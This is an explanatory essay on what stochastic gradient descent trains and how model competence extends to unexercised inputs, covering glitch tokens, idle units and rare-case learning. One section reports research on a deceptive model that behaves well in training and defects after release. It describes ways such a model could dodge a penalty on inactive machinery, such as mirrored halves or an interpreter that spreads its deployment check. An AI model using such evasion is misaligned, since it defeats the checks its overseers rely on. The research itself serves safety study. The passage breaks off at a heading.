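# What stochastic gradient descent trains, and how far a model's competence reaches beyond it

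## What a training step changes, and what it means for a behaviour to be exercised

Developers train almost all modern neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes a model in many small steps. Each step measures the model's error on a small sample of data and shifts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that reduces that error. People then use the trained model on inputs that were not in any sample. A behaviour that the training data never required may be missing or weak on those inputs, or it may work well because it relies on skills that the data did train.

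### One step, with numbers

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, called weights or parameters. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe training as a search: the layout of the network stays fixed, and each setting of the weights picks out a different function. Write θ for the whole list of parameters. A loss function L turns the model's error on a piece of data into a single number, which is low when the output is close to the target. The gradient ∇L lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases and the others stay put. Training moves the parameters the opposite way:

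θ ← θ − η∇L

The developers choose the learning rate η, a small number that scales the step. Variants such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter using a running record of past gradients, but those gradients still come from the data.

The simplest model has a single weight w, which multiplies the input x to give the output ŷ = wx. The weight starts at 0. The one training example has input 1 and target 2, and the loss is ½(ŷ − y)². The model outputs 0, so the loss is ½(0 − 2)² = 2. The slope of the loss with respect to w is (ŷ − y)x = −2, so raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.2. The output rises to 0.2 and the loss falls to 1.62. A second step takes w to 0.38. Each further step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so w approaches 2, where the slope is zero and the weight stops changing.

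A language model has billions of weights, and the gradient for each one depends on the current values of the others. Stein and Raidl give this feedback as one reason why even people with full access to a training run struggle to predict its course. The rule is still as simple as in the example. Stein and Raidl treat the training data as the outside influence on the process, much as temperature is for an ant colony.

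Developers usually apply the rule in three stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and the error is larger when it assigned the actual token a lower probability. In fine-tuning, developers choose prompts and target responses, and the error is larger when the model assigned those responses a lower probability. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and the update makes the better-scoring ones more probable.

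### Inputs, parts and behaviours

"Exercised" can describe an input, a part of the network or a behaviour. An input is exercised if it occurred in training. A parameter or unit (a single artificial neuron) is exercised if it affected the loss on some training input and so received a non-zero gradient. A behaviour is exercised if, during training, the model produced it or was shown it as a target, and the loss or reward scored it.

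Even in the one-weight model, training can thoroughly exercise the only part that handles an input without ever including that input. Input 3 never occurred in training, yet the trained model, with w at 2, outputs 6 for it. The first update, made on input 1, had already moved the output for input 3 from 0 to 0.6.

A part of a model can fully determine the output on a training input and still get no gradient from it. If the weight had started at 2, the model would use it at every training step, but the slope would always be (2 − 2) × 1 = 0, so the weight would never change. (A second weight whose input was 0 throughout training would also never change, in its case because it had no effect on the output.) In pre-training, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token. This loss reaches zero only at p = 1, so tokens that the model predicts well produce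 gradients that are tiny but not zero.

In reinforcement learning, a task often contributes a gradient of exactly zero. A common design has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If all the attempts score the same, the group contributes no gradient, however much of the network was used to produce them. Consistent with this, *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), which studies how to trace a behaviour back to the training attempts it was learned from, found that the size of a step's gradient tracked how many of its groups had differing scores. The gradient's size did not indicate which behaviour the step was training.

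The gap between parts and behaviours matters more for safety, and Adam Jermyn's post *Training Trace Priors* shows why it is hard to close. Jermyn worried about a model that appears to cooperate in training and pursues some other goal after release. Such a model would need machinery for deciding when to defect, and Jermyn suspected that this machinery would stay inactive throughout training. The post therefore proposes penalising models that contain inactive machinery. The proposal concerns circuits of logic gates, each of which outputs 0 or 1, and it penalises a circuit if some gate hardly ever produced one of its two outputs on the training data. In a follow-up, *training trace priors and speed priors*, Jermyn describes the purpose as steering models away from "components that were never tested during training". "Tested" here means active, which is a weaker condition than receiving a gradient.

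Readers soon found ways round it. One described a network built from two mirrored halves, in which a random choice determines which half does the real computation and which does its opposite. Every neuron then fires exactly half the time, whatever the network computes. Jermyn agreed that this works, but thought it easy to penalise because it doubles the network's size. Jermyn worried more about a network that has learned to act as an interpreter, running an internal program line by line. Loops in that program take longer on some inputs than on others, so the check for whether the network is in deployment runs on a different piece of the network each time. Training can therefore exercise every piece of the network without exercising the behaviour that depends on the check, because the check never comes out true. Similarly, on an ordinary computer, a program that nobody has yet run uses the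 same processor instructions as the programs people run every day.

### The selection claim and the absence claim

Two claims about untrained behaviour are easily confused. The *selection claim* is that training exerts pressure on a model only through what happens on the training data. The *absence claim* is that a model has no competence at a behaviour that training never exercised.

The selection claim follows almost directly from the update rule, because the loss depends only on the model's outputs on the sample. Many training recipes add a term that is independent of the data, such as weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. That term can change the model's behaviour on inputs outside the sample, but it does not depend on whether that behaviour is good or bad.

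Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, give a formal version for reinforcement learning. If two policies (rules by which a system picks its actions) produce the same distribution of conduct on every episode that training scores, any training objective computed from those episodes must give them the same value. That is true even if one policy always obeys a norm and the other obeys it only when it expects to be scored. This result seems secure. Baum and colleagues go further and claim that the parameters governing behaviour outside the scored episodes "receive no training signal", so that inductive bias alone fixes them. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and a training method to settle on one way of fitting the data over another.

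This last step assumes that separate parameters govern behaviour on inputs outside the training data. That assumption is false in the one-weight model, where training on input 1 changes the same weight that determines the answer for input 3. Inductive bias contributes to the result because the architecture permits only straight lines through zero, but the training data determined the slope. Training therefore determined the answer for input 3 without applying any pressure to get it right.

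The selection claim therefore does not entail the absence claim. The selection claim concerns what causes a model to change, while the absence claim concerns what the changed function does on inputs where nobody measured it, and a function gives some output for every input. Whether that output is correct depends on the rule that produced the training example. If "1 gives 2" came from a doubling rule, the model's answer of 6 for input 3 is correct. If it came from a rule of adding one, the correct answer is 4 and the model is wrong. The data, the training steps, the final weight and the truth of the selection claim are the same in both cases.

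The philosopher Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, made a similar point about people, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies it to language models. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their record fits addition and "quus" equally well, where quus is a rule that gives x + y when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. No past sum settles whether 68 and 57 should make 125 or 5. Barman and colleagues also tested models on sums. Accuracy was near its ceiling at the lengths that occurred in training and collapsed on longer numbers, though the rule for adding had not changed.

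That looks like support for the absence claim, but other training gives the opposite result. Patriota (2024), in *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer*, trained a very small transformer (the network design behind today's language models) on two-digit numbers only, and reported 100% accuracy in all tests on numbers of up to a thousand digits. If a thousand-digit sum counts as an unexercised behaviour, this result refutes the absence claim as a general law. A defender could reply that it should not count, because Patriota designed the training examples to represent the process that generates a sum. If that process goes column by column, training had covered every step in the long sum. The reply is reasonable, and the dispute is then about how to describe what the network did.

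### When two answers are the same behaviour

The discussion under *Training Trace Priors* contains an example of that dispute. A commenter imagines a model trained on only a few sums, such as 1+3=4, 3+7=10, 2+5=7 and 2+6=8. In every sum, both numbers being added have one digit and the smaller comes first. Someone then asks the model for 10+2, which breaks both patterns, and it outputs 12, which was not the answer to any of the four sums. The commenter thought this did not necessarily show a hidden behaviour, since "exactly the same learned algorithm" might be at work, with no part of the model active for the first time. Deceptive conduct might arise in the same way, when ordinary trained machinery receives the right input. Jermyn accepted the point and restated the original claim in terms of hidden behaviours "suitably defined", though the definition was still to be found.

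It is hard to say whether training exercised a behaviour, because the same event has several correct descriptions. Suppose a model trained on four small sums answers 10+2. Training never exercised "answers 10+2" or "adds with the larger number first", but it exercised "adds two numbers" in every example. This coarser description can't be taken for granted, because the four sums also fit a quus-like rule that gives wrong answers once a two-digit number appears. Saying that training exercised *addition* therefore assumes the generalisation in question.

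*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, reports that researchers have no agreed definition of a capability. Two of the candidate definitions it gives fit this example. Under the first, a capability is a target function g, and a model f has it over a domain A if f and g approximately agree on every input in A. Anyone using this definition must say whether A includes two-digit numbers. Under the second, a model has the capability of addition if some circuit in it (a subset of its connections that does a particular job) can add, whether or not that circuit is active. The question is then whether the model uses the same circuit for 10+2 as for 2+6.

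Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, took Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and sorted addition problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each kind, Sun disrupted the model's internal connections one at a time and ranked them by how much the disruption mattered, then compared the rankings across kinds. How many ways of adding the model has depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same. At a required correlation of 0.4, all 64 kinds form one cluster. At 0.6 they form about five, and as the requirement approaches 1, every kind becomes its own cluster. The data don't show which threshold is right, though the finer divisions do match differences in performance to some extent. A person who can do 10+2 can also do 2+10, but at greater lengths, swapping the lengths of the two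 operands changed the model's accuracy by more than 20% in some cases.

It doesn't have to make one. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained a small model on sums in which letters could stand for numbers. After training on b=17 and 14+b=31, the model also gave 31 for b+14, although it had not seen the terms in that order. New pairs of plain numbers were harder, and the model handled them only when training had included about 870 sums, a quarter of the 59² possible pairs. The four sums in the commenter's example would therefore probably teach a real network very little, so the example is best read as a thought experiment.

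The algorithm a model learns is also not necessarily the one taught at school. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) followed transformers as they learned to multiply a 40-digit number by a single digit. The models learned the digits of the answer from both ends inwards, regardless of the order in which the researchers had them write the digits. A pupil working with carries would start at the lowest digit. However, the order in which a model learns the digits is only indirect evidence of the procedure it ends up using.

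The same problem with descriptions arises outside arithmetic. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of a language model, each with a different behaviour, and then trained one small add-on that makes all the copies state what they had learned. The add-on also worked on models that had been fine-tuned in very different ways. This is an exercised behaviour on new inputs if we describe it as "reports what fine-tuning taught it", but if the description names the particular habit a model reports, it can be an unexercised behaviour that the model performs well.

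How much the absence claim asserts also depends on how we describe a behaviour. If every distinct input counts as its own behaviour, the claim is false of any useful model, because such models routinely answer new questions correctly. If everything a language model does counts as predicting the next token, training has exercised all of it and the claim applies to nothing. The claim is substantive only for descriptions between these extremes, such as "adds numbers longer than any in training". Patriota's network could do that, but the models Barman and colleagues tested could not.

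## Parts of a network that training never adjusts

In a linear model, the rule that a weight never changes if its input is always 0 is a special case of a result that takes only a few lines to prove. A linear model multiplies each feature of its input (each number in the list x) by a weight and adds up the products, so its output is ŷ = w·x. Its gradient on a training input is always some number times that input. With the loss from the one-weight example, that number is the error, ŷ − y. Each SGD step therefore adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, and after any number of steps

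w = w₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

where w₀ is the list of starting weights, x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, and the numbers c₁ to cₙ depend on the errors and the learning rate. Now take any direction v at right angles to every training input, so that v·xᵢ = 0 for each of them. Multiplying both sides by v gives v·w = v·w₀. However long training runs, the weights keep their starting value in that direction.

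Developers usually start a model's weights at small random values. Suppose a linear model with two features starts with weights (0, 0.7), and that in training the second feature is always 0 and the target is twice the first. The second entry of every gradient is then 0, so training moves the weights to (2, 0.7), leaving the second at its random starting value. On the input (1, 1), the model outputs 2 + 0.7 = 2.7. The right answer is 2 if the true rule ignores the second feature, or −3 if it subtracts five times that feature. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the model outputs 2.7 in either case.

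Adam can move weights in directions that SGD never does, because it rescales the step for each weight separately. If every training input is a multiple of (1, 2), SGD never moves the weights along (2, −1). Adam's first step changes both weights by about the same amount, so it has a component along (2, −1). A weight whose own gradient is always exactly 0 doesn't change under Adam either, because rescaling 0 still gives 0.

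Weight decay does move an idle weight. With decay, the update becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

where λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, each step multiplies every weight by 0.999 before the data have their effect. The idle weight falls from 0.7 to 0.26 after 1,000 steps and to 0.005 after 5,000. The other weight feels the same pull, but the data keep pulling it back, and it settles at 1.98 if the first feature is always 1 in training. The output on (1, 1) therefore drifts from 2.7 towards 1.98. That is nearly right if the second feature doesn't matter and badly wrong if the rule subtracts five times its value. Decay has replaced a random guess about the second feature with the guess that it has no effect. (This makes weight decay look like a way to clear out hidden machinery, provided the machinery really is idle.)

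### Tokens that never occur in the training text

Large language models contain weights in almost exactly this position. A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before the model receives it. Developers build the tokenizer before training the model, often from a smaller and different collection of text. Most use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A string that was common in the tokenizer's text can get its own token but never appear in the model's training text. The best-known example is the username SolidGoldMagikarp.

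The model looks up each input token in a table called the input embedding, which holds one row of numbers per token. Looking up a row is the same as multiplying the table by a list that has a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. If a token never occurs in the training data, its position always holds a 0, so its row gets no gradient. Baum and colleagues' claim that some parameters receive no training signal is literally true of this row.

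The token also has a row in the output embedding, the table that the model uses to make predictions, and that row does change. At each position in the text, the model has computed a list of numbers h that summarises what it has read. It scores every token in the vocabulary by multiplying the token's output row u by h, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a token is not the right answer and the model gave it probability p, the gradient for its row is ph, so the update is

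u ← u − ηph

Each prediction in training lowers the scores of the wrong tokens in similar contexts. A token that occurs in the training data is pushed back up whenever it is the right answer, but an unseen token never is, so every prediction pushes it down. The pushes shrink as the probability the model gives the token shrinks, but that probability never reaches 0. All the unseen tokens receive nearly the same pushes, so their output rows end up pointing in a similar direction.

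Some models use a single table for both input and output embeddings, an arrangement called tied embeddings. When training lowers the predicted probability of an unseen token, it then also changes the vector the model receives when that token appears in its input, though it never adjusts the vector to be useful as an input.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these effects to find such tokens in models with public weights. For models with separate input and output tables, they measured the length of each input row, because an idle row either shrinks towards zero under weight decay or keeps its initial length, which is typically small. For models with tied embeddings, they needed a few tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders the developers had reserved. They averaged the output rows of these tokens and ranked the other tokens by how closely their rows pointed in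 the same direction as the average.

A ranking does not show where the problem tokens end, so Land and Bartolo tested the top 2% of candidates on the model itself. They left out tokens that ordinary text can never produce and tokens that stand for only part of a character. They put each remaining candidate into three repetitive prompts that lead a model to repeat a normal token almost automatically. One prompt described a device that echoes its input and gave many examples. They counted a candidate as a confirmed problem token if the model gave it a probability below 1% in all three prompts.

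Land and Bartolo could check the method on OLMo v1.7 because its developers had shared counts of how often each token occurred in training. The indicators tracked those counts closely for both common and rare tokens. When Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed, of which 175 were already on the 2% shortlist.

| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
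|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

Land and Bartolo confirmed that typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was "under-trained" in the models they tested. They reserve "untrained" for tokens with clear evidence that they never occurred in training, so the counts include some tokens that were only very rare. The two Gemma models have vocabularies of the same size but very different counts, so something besides the vocabulary also affects the count.

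Reused tokenizers provide good evidence that the main cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokenizer but trained on different data, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. SolidGoldMagikarp is on the confirmed list for GPT-J but not on the one for GPT-2. GPT-NeoX used the same dataset for its tokenizer and its training, and it has only 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo reused the GPT-NeoX tokenizer with different training data, and the number rose to 178. A single document can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a model for programming, to one file that repeated a string of dummy Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be.

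The models also show that weights training never adjusts can either keep their starting values or shrink under weight decay. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so the rows of unseen tokens kept their starting values and could not be identified by their length. OLMo v1.7 applied decay to the embeddings, and these rows shrank almost to zero. In the Pythia and GPT-NeoX models, decay acted only on weights that took part in the current step, so it did not affect the rows of unseen tokens. Inferring that a token was unused from its short row therefore requires knowing how the developers set up weight decay. A reader made this objection to Lennart Finke's post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, which inferred facts about OpenAI's training text from the embeddings of a model the company had released. The reader pointed out that the inference also requires separate input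 and output tables.

The later layers of the network process an idle row as they would any other, so the output can be fluent but irrelevant. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The model could answer a question about the game studio Nitrome because its tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome". When the user left out the space between "The" and "Nitrome", the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry.

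### Glitch tokens in 2026

Researchers now use "glitch token" for many more tokens than those that training missed. Li and colleagues asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and classed it as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517 tokens. They also found that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in the embedding table, and used this to build a faster detector. *GlitchMiner* (2024) instead searches for tokens that leave the model especially uncertain about what comes next.

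Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, applied the same three kinds of test to the full vocabularies of ten models, using prompts from the group's earlier *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026). The share of tokens that failed at least one test ranged from 11.86% (Qwen3.8-27B) to 19.5% (Mistral-7B). For Llama-3.1-8B, 11,733 tokens failed the repetition test alone, while Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Land and Bartolo tested only a shortlist and counted a token only if the model gave it almost no probability in all three prompts. Tang and colleagues tested every token and counted any that the model failed to copy exactly from a single prompt, so their higher count isn't evidence that the problem has grown since 2024.

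*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to their appearing too rarely in the pre-training text. The OLMo counts support this explanation for the narrow group, but it probably does not explain why nearly a fifth of Mistral-7B's vocabulary counts as glitch tokens. A model receives a token as one row of numbers, without its letters, so it can use a word correctly in a sentence and still fail to spell it or count its characters. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens in each model failed only the counting test.

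Tang and colleagues repair glitch tokens without changing the model, by replacing each one with other tokens that spell the same text. For example, "fortawesome" is a single token. When asked about it, the model described a game about building forts, but with a space in the middle of the word, it correctly described a library of icons. This shows that the model had learned about the icon library, but the single token did not give access to what it had learned. The method searches for the best replacement for each glitch token, and it fixed 85.1% of them on average. On more realistic tasks, such as copying text or completing variable names, accuracy on five models rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so the repair is far from complete. About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens had no alternative spelling because they were already very short.

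### Units and experts that receive no gradient

Training can also stop adjusting the weights of a hidden unit. Many networks use units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Take a unit that computes max(0, 3x − 10), and suppose x stays between 0 and 1 in training. The sum is always negative, so the unit always outputs 0. Small changes to the 3 or the 10 would not change the output, so both get a gradient of zero. The weight on the unit's outgoing connection also gets a gradient of zero, because its input is always 0. If x is 5 after release, the unit outputs 5 and sends it through a connection that training did not adjust while the unit's output was 0.

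*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) studies why networks become worse at learning new tasks after long training on a series of earlier ones. A unit is saturated when small changes to its weighted sum don't affect its output. The paper proves that if a unit is saturated on every input it receives, its incoming weights stay fixed under SGD. The theorem assumes that the unit stays saturated, but in a deep network the layers below continue to change and may move the unit out of saturation.

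The same theorem also covers a case in which the weights do move. If two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they compute the same thing and receive the same gradients, so training changes both in the same way. The difference between their weights is a combination that training leaves unchanged, like the idle direction in the linear model. Joudaki and colleagues built such copies into small networks, and ordinary SGD kept the copies together, but a single step with random noise about 1% as large as the gradient was enough for them to start drifting apart.

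Mixture-of-experts models can leave much larger blocks of weights idle. Some of their layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. An expert that gets no tokens in a training step has no effect on the loss, so it receives no gradient. This imbalance can grow, because the experts that happen to get more tokens early on improve, and the router then sends them even more.

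Developers usually counter this with load balancing, which adds a term to the loss. For N experts, a common choice is

N(f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that went to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gave it. With four experts and all the traffic going to one of them, the term is close to 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. With an even split, it is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. The gradient of this term lowers the router's probabilities for busy experts and so leaves more for the others. Some designs instead raise the score of a neglected expert by a small offset until it gets its share. Either way the expert receives gradients, but only from the tokens that the router sends to it. The router may send it something quite different after release.

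### Familiar tokens in unfamiliar sequences

The repair in *GlitchPatch* gives the model a sequence of tokens that its tokenizer would never produce. The tokenizer always splits a given word the same way, so the training data may contain "cat" only as a single token, never as "c" followed by "at". The repair still works, which suggests that a model can be competent on particular inputs without having been trained on them.

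Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Broken Tokens?*, using 20 benchmarks. They split the text of each question either at random places or into single characters, and compared the models' scores with their scores on normal input. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which did best on normal input, also lost the least, keeping 93.4% of its performance under random splitting and 90.8% under splitting into characters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

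On some tasks, the unfamiliar splitting improved accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do when they write 1,000,000, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Grouping from the right lines up the powers of ten, though the model had been trained only on digits grouped from the left.

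When "cat" is split strangely into "C" and "at", only the sequence is new to the model. Both tokens are very common in the training data, so training has adjusted their embedding rows many times, unlike the row for SolidGoldMagikarp. Training has also adjusted the later layers to combine pieces into words, because every tokenizer splits rare words and misspellings into several tokens.

That is only part of the explanation, because models that had only been pre-trained did badly. Given a question split into characters, they produced text full of odd repetitions and misspelled words such as "haviin". At most 32% of the words they wrote were on a list of common English words. Models mostly learned to reply fluently during fine-tuning on instructions and responses, although that fine-tuning also used normal splits. Zheng and colleagues ran two tests to find out what fine-tuning had added. The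 pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B could repeat a strangely split word 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%, so both recognised the words. Both scored close to chance (48.2% and 55.8%) when asked which of two words was misspelled, when the other was correct but strangely split.

The likely explanation is that both models treat the strange splits as spelling mistakes. A pre-trained model continues a text in the same style, so it adds mistakes of its own. Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer clearly however badly the user writes. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model without markers separating the instruction from the response, the share of correctly spelled words fell from 79% to 7%. The fine-tuned model therefore copes with inputs it never saw by combining word recognition, learned in pre-training, with the habit of replying in its own style, learned in fine-tuning.

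The result is weaker outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages. Under random splitting, Llama-3.1-8B lost the most, with scores falling by 23.7% on average. The average loss was 11.4% for Qwen3-8B, while Gemma-3-12B lost only 9.9%. Llama had lost about 12% in the earlier English tests, though those used different tasks and a different splitting method. Scores fell more in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many small pieces. English was comparatively stable, which Ghosh and Jyothi connect with its large share of the pre-training text. This fits the idea that the pieces and the skill of assembling them must both be well trained. Ghosh and Jyothi also found that fine-tuning on varied splits of English text alone made the models more robust in other languages.

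Even in English, replacing a glitch token with familiar pieces doesn't always work. When Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens with single characters or bytes, they fixed only about half of them.

### How much of a network stays untouched

Weights that training never adjusts are a very small part of an ordinary language model. Each row of the embedding table in Llama 3 8B holds 4,096 weights, so the input rows of its 556 confirmed tokens hold about 2.3 million, or roughly 0.03% of the model's 8 billion. Some of those tokens probably did occur a few times in training. Most of the other weights are in layers that process every token of every text, unless the model is a mixture of experts.

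The linear result applies to directions as well as single weights, so even a layer that is always active could in principle have a direction that training never adjusts. The gradient for the weights feeding one unit is always a multiple of the list of values entering the layer, so a direction stays untouched only if it is at right angles to every such list during training. In a layer that receives 4,096 values, 4,096 linearly independent lists are enough to rule that out, and pre-training supplies trillions of lists. The lists may still all be nearly at right angles to some direction, in which case training adjusts the layer only slightly along it.

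When a model without experts does something its training never required, it almost always uses weights that training adjusted for other purposes.

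## Why rare cases are learned slowly and poorly

A gradient doesn't have to be zero to leave a weight badly trained. SGD follows the average gradient over the data, and a case that makes up a small share of the data also makes up a small share of that average. If case k has frequency πₖ and loss Lₖ, the training loss for c cases is

L = π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + π_c L_c

A weight that serves only case k therefore gets that case's gradient multiplied by πₖ.

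*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) works through a simple example. Each case k has its own weight wₖ, whose right value is 0, and a loss Lₖ = ½wₖ². If the case makes up a fraction πₖ of the examples and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies wₖ by 1 − ηπₖ. With η = 1, the weight for a case that appears once in a hundred examples gets halfway to 0 in 69 steps. For a case that appears once in a million, this takes about 693,000 steps, or 10,000 times as many. Raising the learning rate helps only up to η = 200, where the rare case's weight still takes about 3,500 steps to get halfway. Above that, each step moves the more common case's weight farther from 0.

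In practice SGD uses small batches, so the rare case contributes nothing to most steps and a lot to a few. On average, the model learns it at the same speed as it would with full batches.

### What Adam changes

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and takes the step

η × (average gradient) ÷ √(average squared gradient)

If the gradient is steady, its size cancels out. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.000001 moves as fast as one with a steady gradient of 0.01, which is 10,000 times larger.

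If the gradient arrives in isolated bursts, Adam reduces the handicap but doesn't remove it. With Adam's usual settings, a new gradient g adds 0.1g to the running average of gradients and 0.001g² to the running average of squared gradients. The first step after a long gap is therefore η × 0.1 ÷ √0.001, or about 3.2η, and the steps that follow as the averages fade bring the total to about 32η. A weight that gets a gradient once in 10,000 steps moves at about 0.3% of the speed of a weight that gets one at every step. Under SGD, it would move at 0.01% of that speed if the gradients were of equal size.

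Language is well suited to studying this effect because a few words are very common and a great many are rare. The k-th most frequent word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law), so rare words together make up a large part of any text. Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia articles, once with SGD and once with Adam. They sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about 10% of the text, and tracked the loss on each group. Adam made progress on all ten groups, but SGD made little or no progress on the rare ones, and after 15,000 steps its loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training.

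Under SGD, the loss on a rare token can rise during training because the token's few appearances as the right answer may take a long time to offset all the predictions that push its output row down.

Rare words might be harder to predict for reasons other than their rarity, so Kunstner and colleagues built an image dataset in which they controlled how often each class appeared. They took the ten handwritten digits of a standard dataset, with about 5,000 images each, and added 10,240 new classes with five images each. The new images were copies of the old ones with a small barcode in the corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of this data, while Adam learned both halves. Both methods reached negligible error within 200 steps when trained on the barcoded images alone, where every class was equally frequent, so the rare images were not inherently hard to learn. The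 gap between the two methods also appeared when every step used the whole dataset, so random sampling of batches did not cause it.

Rarity doesn't always slow learning. Kunstner and colleagues point out that if the training inputs are all at right angles to each other, gradient descent learns each example separately, at a speed that doesn't depend on how common its class is. Common classes have an advantage because their examples resemble each other, so a training step on one also improves the model's predictions on the others.

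Adam also helps less when common and rare cases share a weight. Suppose a case with frequency 0.01 and a case with frequency 0.000001 use the same weight, and their gradients are a and b. The average gradient is 0.01a + 0.000001b. Adam rescales this sum as a whole, so the common case still counts 10,000 times as much. If the two cases need opposite changes, the weight moves the way the common case needs until a is 10,000 times smaller than b. Most weights in a language model are shared like this.

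Some newer training methods address this by adjusting the update to a whole table of weights at once. Muon, for example, evens out the update's strength across the different directions in the table. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon learns rare classes better than Adam, mainly through the parts of a transformer that store associations. For a simplified one-layer model, the paper proves that Muon learns all classes about equally well, while Adam can leave large differences in error between classes, depending on how the model represents its inputs.

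### When one feature crowds out another

A useful feature can also get too little gradient because another feature already gives the right answer. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, and two features each point to the right one. The first is in every training example and the second is in one in ten. The gradient from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The first feature soon brings p close to 1 on every example, which leaves almost no gradient for the second.

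After 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, a model with one weight per feature gives the right answer a probability of 63% when the second feature appears alone. If the first feature had been missing from training, the same steps would have raised that probability to 99%.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", using a similar model with one frequent and one less frequent feature. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength. They defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens with two linked features of unequal strength, though the proof assumes a very wide network whose output is almost linear in its weights. In a small experiment with an ordinary network, neither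 training longer nor switching to Adam made the network use the neglected feature.

They then tested the idea on images of digits coloured red or green. The network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only the digit's shape could score at most 75%. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. A network trained on grey versions scored 73.0% on the test, so the shapes were learnable. Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, and the training loss did not penalise relying on it.

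In a second experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in about 162,000 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 (0.85%) showed blond men. The network's accuracy was 94.61% on average but only 40.35% on blond men. They then added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the model from becoming so confident that the gradient vanishes. Accuracy on blond men rose to 83.24%, while the average fell to 91.64%. They tuned the penalty's four settings for this task, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. Still, both runs used the same photographs, so the data contained enough information to recognise blond men much better than the network did after ordinary training.

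A model learns rare facts poorly for a different reason. When a fact it doesn't know appears, the model predicts it badly and the gradient is large, but the fact doesn't appear often enough for the model to learn it well.

### How many exposures a fact needs

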